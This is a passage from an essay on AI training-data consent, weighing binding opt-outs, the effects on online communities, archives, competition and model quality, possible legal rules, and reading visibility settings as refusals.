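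Better tools would remove much of this burden without any new law. A single signal that every collector read, such as the robots.txt entry that four AI companies have promised to support, would replace dozens of forms. But it would save Alice work only if collectors acted on it and she didn't have to check whether each company had.

### Communities and money

People who can't refuse training may stop posting, which is a loss to their readers. The best evidence comes from the stock photography site Unsplash, which in August 2020 released data on 25,000 of its photos for uses including commercial AI training. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was included with others on the site. Those included left at a higher rate, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Their reaction is striking because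 they had already let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially.

The same photographers did not cut back on Instagram, so they seem to have turned against Unsplash without giving up photography. Professionals and the more successful photographers reacted most strongly, which suggests that many feared competition from AI. Members of a patients' forum have no such income to protect, so they might react less strongly or for different reasons.

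Other declines have less to do with consent. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell sharply after ChatGPT came out. Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. A binding opt-out wouldn't bring back programmers who now ask a chatbot instead, because they aren't protesting about training. But it could keep people who would happily stay public if their refusal of AI training were honored. At present, the most dependable way for them to refuse is to lock their posts, which also shuts out the human readers they wanted.

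Many people also find it unfair that companies profit from posts whose authors get nothing. Mike Masnick doubts there is much money to share. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), he guesses that even the site's 80,000 articles are worth little to developers who train on billions of items. Social media posts would earn even less. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, and if Reddit split that among a hundred million people, each would get 60 cents a year.

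Opting out doesn't pay anyone, so unfair profit is a better argument for taxing AI companies, or for making them give something back to the public, than for honouring opt-outs. It is a stronger argument for honouring opt-outs when people act together. *Good Question!* describes "data leverage", in which contributors bargain with a company that depends on their work by threatening to withhold it. They can't make that threat if the company is allowed to take the work anyway.

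### Archives, journalists and other automated readers

Noble, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), opposes stronger preference signals because others besides AI companies also read the web automatically. Journalists and watchdog groups use crawlers to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old pages, and some accessibility tools depend on automated reading. Noble fears that binding signals would give website operators "veto power" over all of these uses.

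In August 2025, for example, Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its posts from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and announced that it would block the archive from everything except its homepage (The Verge, quoted in Willison, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*). The archive could then record which posts were popular on a given day, but not the replies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Reddit had blocked Bing and several smaller search engines for similar reasons a year earlier.

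This example also supports making preferences binding. Reddit shut out the archive because it couldn't stop AI companies from using the archived copies. If a site's opt-out from AI training bound anyone who obtained a copy of its pages, the site could let archivists in and still keep the pages out of training. Reddit might have blocked the archive anyway, since it sells access to its posts, but it would have had less justification.

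Much therefore depends on how broad the binding refusal is. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa warns that a broad opt-out may also block the summaries and translations that readers rely on. Masnick accepts that some sites may reasonably block bots that gather training data, and objects mainly when a site tries to stop a program from opening a page at a user's request. He takes a harder line in his October 2025 article on Reddit's lawsuit, calling text and data mining "a part of the open internet". One Techdirt reader replied that, if forced to choose, many people will decide they don't believe in an open internet after all.

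A rule that applied only to training, with a research exception like the one in European copyright law, would address most of Noble's concerns. Researchers would still sometimes have to argue about whether they qualified for the exception.

### Companies that can afford to comply

Masnick also worries that restrictions will leave the web open only to "those with the largest wallets". Unlike Google, a start-up probably can't afford a licence from Reddit. Solove and Hartzog make a similar objection to banning all scraping, since platforms that already hold huge amounts of data could keep training on it while smaller rivals had nothing to train on.

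Making refusals binding would favour large platforms over smaller competitors if the rule applied only to outsiders. Suppose Meta and a ten-person start-up both want to train on Alice's public Instagram posts, and she has refused. If the rule covers only scrapers, Meta can use the posts and the start-up can't. If it also covers platforms and their licensees, neither company can use them, and Meta can't sell others permission to do so. Meta would still have the advantage of holding other users' posts, but Alice's refusal wouldn't increase it.

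Noble thinks the same problem could also arise from the work of Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF group that is developing ways for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. Sites could then admit only approved crawlers and charge for approval, which would exclude researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay. A law that made refusals enforceable would give sites less reason to restrict access this way, though a site that wanted the fees would still do it.

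### What models would miss

If reputable sites refuse training and unreliable ones don't, models may learn from worse material. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how such refusals affect performance. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text, with and without pages from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. Honouring the refusals removed 8% of the text. On ten general tests, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

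But the compliant model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements written to fool it, and leaving out medical sites that had refused also hurt performance. The general scores are also less reassuring than they look, because the models were so weak. Both scored 32 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, where guessing would give 25. A much larger model might lose knowledge that these models never had.

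Fan and colleagues think removing the news made little difference partly because other sites had republished it. This is reassuring for anyone worried about gaps in training data, but it is a problem for the publishers, because their refusals did not cover the copies.

With social media, the gap would be in whose lives the training data covers. If people with chronic illnesses refuse more often than healthy people, chatbots may become less useful to patients in particular. A developer could fill that gap by asking patients to volunteer their posts or by paying for them. This would take more work than scraping, but the developer's need for such posts doesn't oblige Alice to supply hers.

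### Collectors who would obey anyway

A signal that nobody enforces reduces the data available only to collectors who honor it. The IETF group's charter excludes technical enforcement of preferences and auditing of AI training. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, in which they promise to follow machine-readable preferences. The companies accepting the limits are therefore those that were already the most willing to do so.

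Voluntary opt-out signals mainly restrict the developers who choose to honor them. A law could address this by making the signals binding, but outsiders rarely see what a company trained on. Unless developers have to disclose their sources or allow audits, a binding rule would also mainly restrict those who comply honestly.

Authors also usually depend on the platform to enforce their preferences. Chicago Policy Review's *To Protect Privacy Rights on the Internet, Common Law Needs a Reboot* (2021) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel to let users sue for invasion of privacy when a scraper wilfully breaks certain promises it made to a platform. This would help Alice only if the scraper had accepted the platform's terms, and Reddit has yet to prove that Anthropic accepted its terms.

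Regulators have a stronger remedy. Solove and Hartzog say that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could order a company to delete models built on improperly gathered data, but they doubt it would dare to do this to a product as popular as ChatGPT. Even so, the companies with the most users are easier to find and sue than an anonymous scraper. A rule that only those companies obeyed would still cover the models most people use.

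### Four rules for three posts

Lawmakers could choose among at least four rules. The rules differ most clearly in how they treat a post whose author has said nothing about training, a post whose author has refused, and a post the author deleted after a collector had copied it.

| Rule | Silent post | Refusing post | Deleted post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The collector may use it | The collector may use it | The collector may keep and use its copy |
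| Opt-out | The collector may use it | The collector must leave it out | The collector may use its copy, unless deletion counts as a refusal |
| Opt-in | The collector must get permission | The collector must leave it out | The collector must leave it out, unless the author agreed to training and deletion doesn't withdraw that |
| Varies with purpose | The collector must show that its purpose qualifies | A qualifying purpose may override the refusal | A qualifying purpose may justify keeping the copy |

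Most posts carry no stated preference about AI training, so the choice between opt-out and opt-in determines whether developers can use them. Opt-out favours developers by allowing their use, while opt-in would exclude posts by many people who don't mind. Dan wants his sewing machine guides to be used to train chatbots, but under opt-in they would be excluded until he found the right setting.

Opt-in works badly if platforms can get permission too easily. Solove and Hartzog call consent in most privacy laws "fictional" because people click "accept" without understanding what they are accepting. A platform could put consent to AI training in its sign-up form, collect millions of clicks and sell the posts. A user who clicked "accept" would then be worse off than if she had used an opt-out, because the company could point to her agreement.

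Any rule except "no duty" needs a separate provision for deleted posts. A collector could check whether each post still exists before training on it, but fetching billions of pages again is expensive, and a missing page may only have moved. A cheaper method would be for platforms to publish lists of deleted posts and for collectors to remove those posts before each training run. Fediverse servers already notify one another of deletions. A public list would need to identify posts without repeating their contents, since it would otherwise expose what people had tried to hide by deleting them.

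Solove and Hartzog prefer a rule that depends on purpose, allowing mass scraping of personal data only if it served the public interest. The expected benefits to society would have to outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's own gain, and the public would have a fair say in which uses qualified. Companies could still profit, but greater workplace efficiency would not be enough to justify scraping. Websites could keep using their own data for harmless purposes if they also let others collect it in the public interest. That condition would have made it harder for Reddit to shut out the Internet Archive.

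This would protect Bob, whose friend posted the hospital photo, even if he didn't know the photo existed. But it wouldn't really make preferences binding, since a good enough purpose could override Alice's refusal. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may explain a rash to one person and write advertisements for another. Solove and Hartzog concede that the framework would be difficult to create and would be contested.

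### Permission with conditions

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking each request to an AI system against a registry of artists' conditions. Refusal would be the default, but artists could allow particular uses, set a time limit or change their minds.

In one example, someone asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. A registry records that Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original material but not with somebody else's song, so the system declines and suggests changing the request.

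This check would miss Alice's post, because someone who asks a chatbot about sunlight and joint pain gives the system no name or post to look up. Hutiri and colleagues accept that their method can't obtain consent for generic requests, which probably include almost every question that a social media post could help to answer. The check would work better if someone asked for an imitation of Alice's posts, as long as the system could tell which Alice they meant.

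Their scheme still improves on current opt-outs because permission can expire and can cover one use without covering the rest, which would suit posts. Alice might allow a lupus researcher to train a diagnostic model for two years and refuse everyone else. When the permission expired, the researcher would have to stop using the model or retrain it without her posts. Few developers would accept that condition for one patient, but a hospital might accept it if a thousand patients were involved.

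### Reading a visibility setting as a refusal

Collectors would need fewer new signals if they could infer authors' wishes from existing settings. Mastodon's followers-only setting is the easier case. When Alice chooses it, she excludes everyone she hasn't accepted as a follower, including AI companies. A company could get the post only from her server, a follower or another server that received it, and any of them would be passing it beyond the audience she chose. Solove and Hartzog report that the Dutch data protection regulator lists scraping protected social media accounts among the practices it considers prohibited.

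The best argument against reading this setting as a refusal is that it limits who may read a post rather than what readers may do with it. Alice may be using it to hide from an abusive former partner and have no objection to AI. An author who automatically accepts every follower has also hardly chosen a small audience. But these are reasons to ask Alice, and a collector that hasn't asked should assume she meant to exclude it.

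It is much harder to decide whether quiet public should count as a refusal of training. The argument for treating it as one starts from Xiao's claim in *Bad Bots* that people post personal information publicly in an environment of obscurity and trust. Someone who chooses quiet public has asked for more obscurity than the default provides, even though staying out of search may mean fewer readers. Training offers the poster even less than search does, so a person who turned down search would probably turn down training too.

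However, people also choose quiet public for reasons unrelated to AI training. Someone posting a long thread may use it simply to avoid filling everyone's live feed. A crawler may also miss the setting. Treating quiet public as a refusal of training also creates a risk for other users, because companies would soon argue that ordinary public posts imply consent, even though most people leave their posts on public because it is the default.

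A wrong guess can harm the author much more than the developer. A developer that wrongly treats the train enthusiast's post as a refusal loses one post, but if it wrongly treats Alice's post as permission, she can't get it back out of the model. That favours leaving out quiet-public posts whenever the collector can see the setting, unless the author has separately agreed to training. The same reasoning would also favour leaving out posts from people who chose nothing, which would make training opt-in. A quiet-public setting is somewhat better evidence of a refusal than no choice at all, because the author at least asked for less exposure, but a separate setting for AI training would let collectors know each author's choice without guessing.
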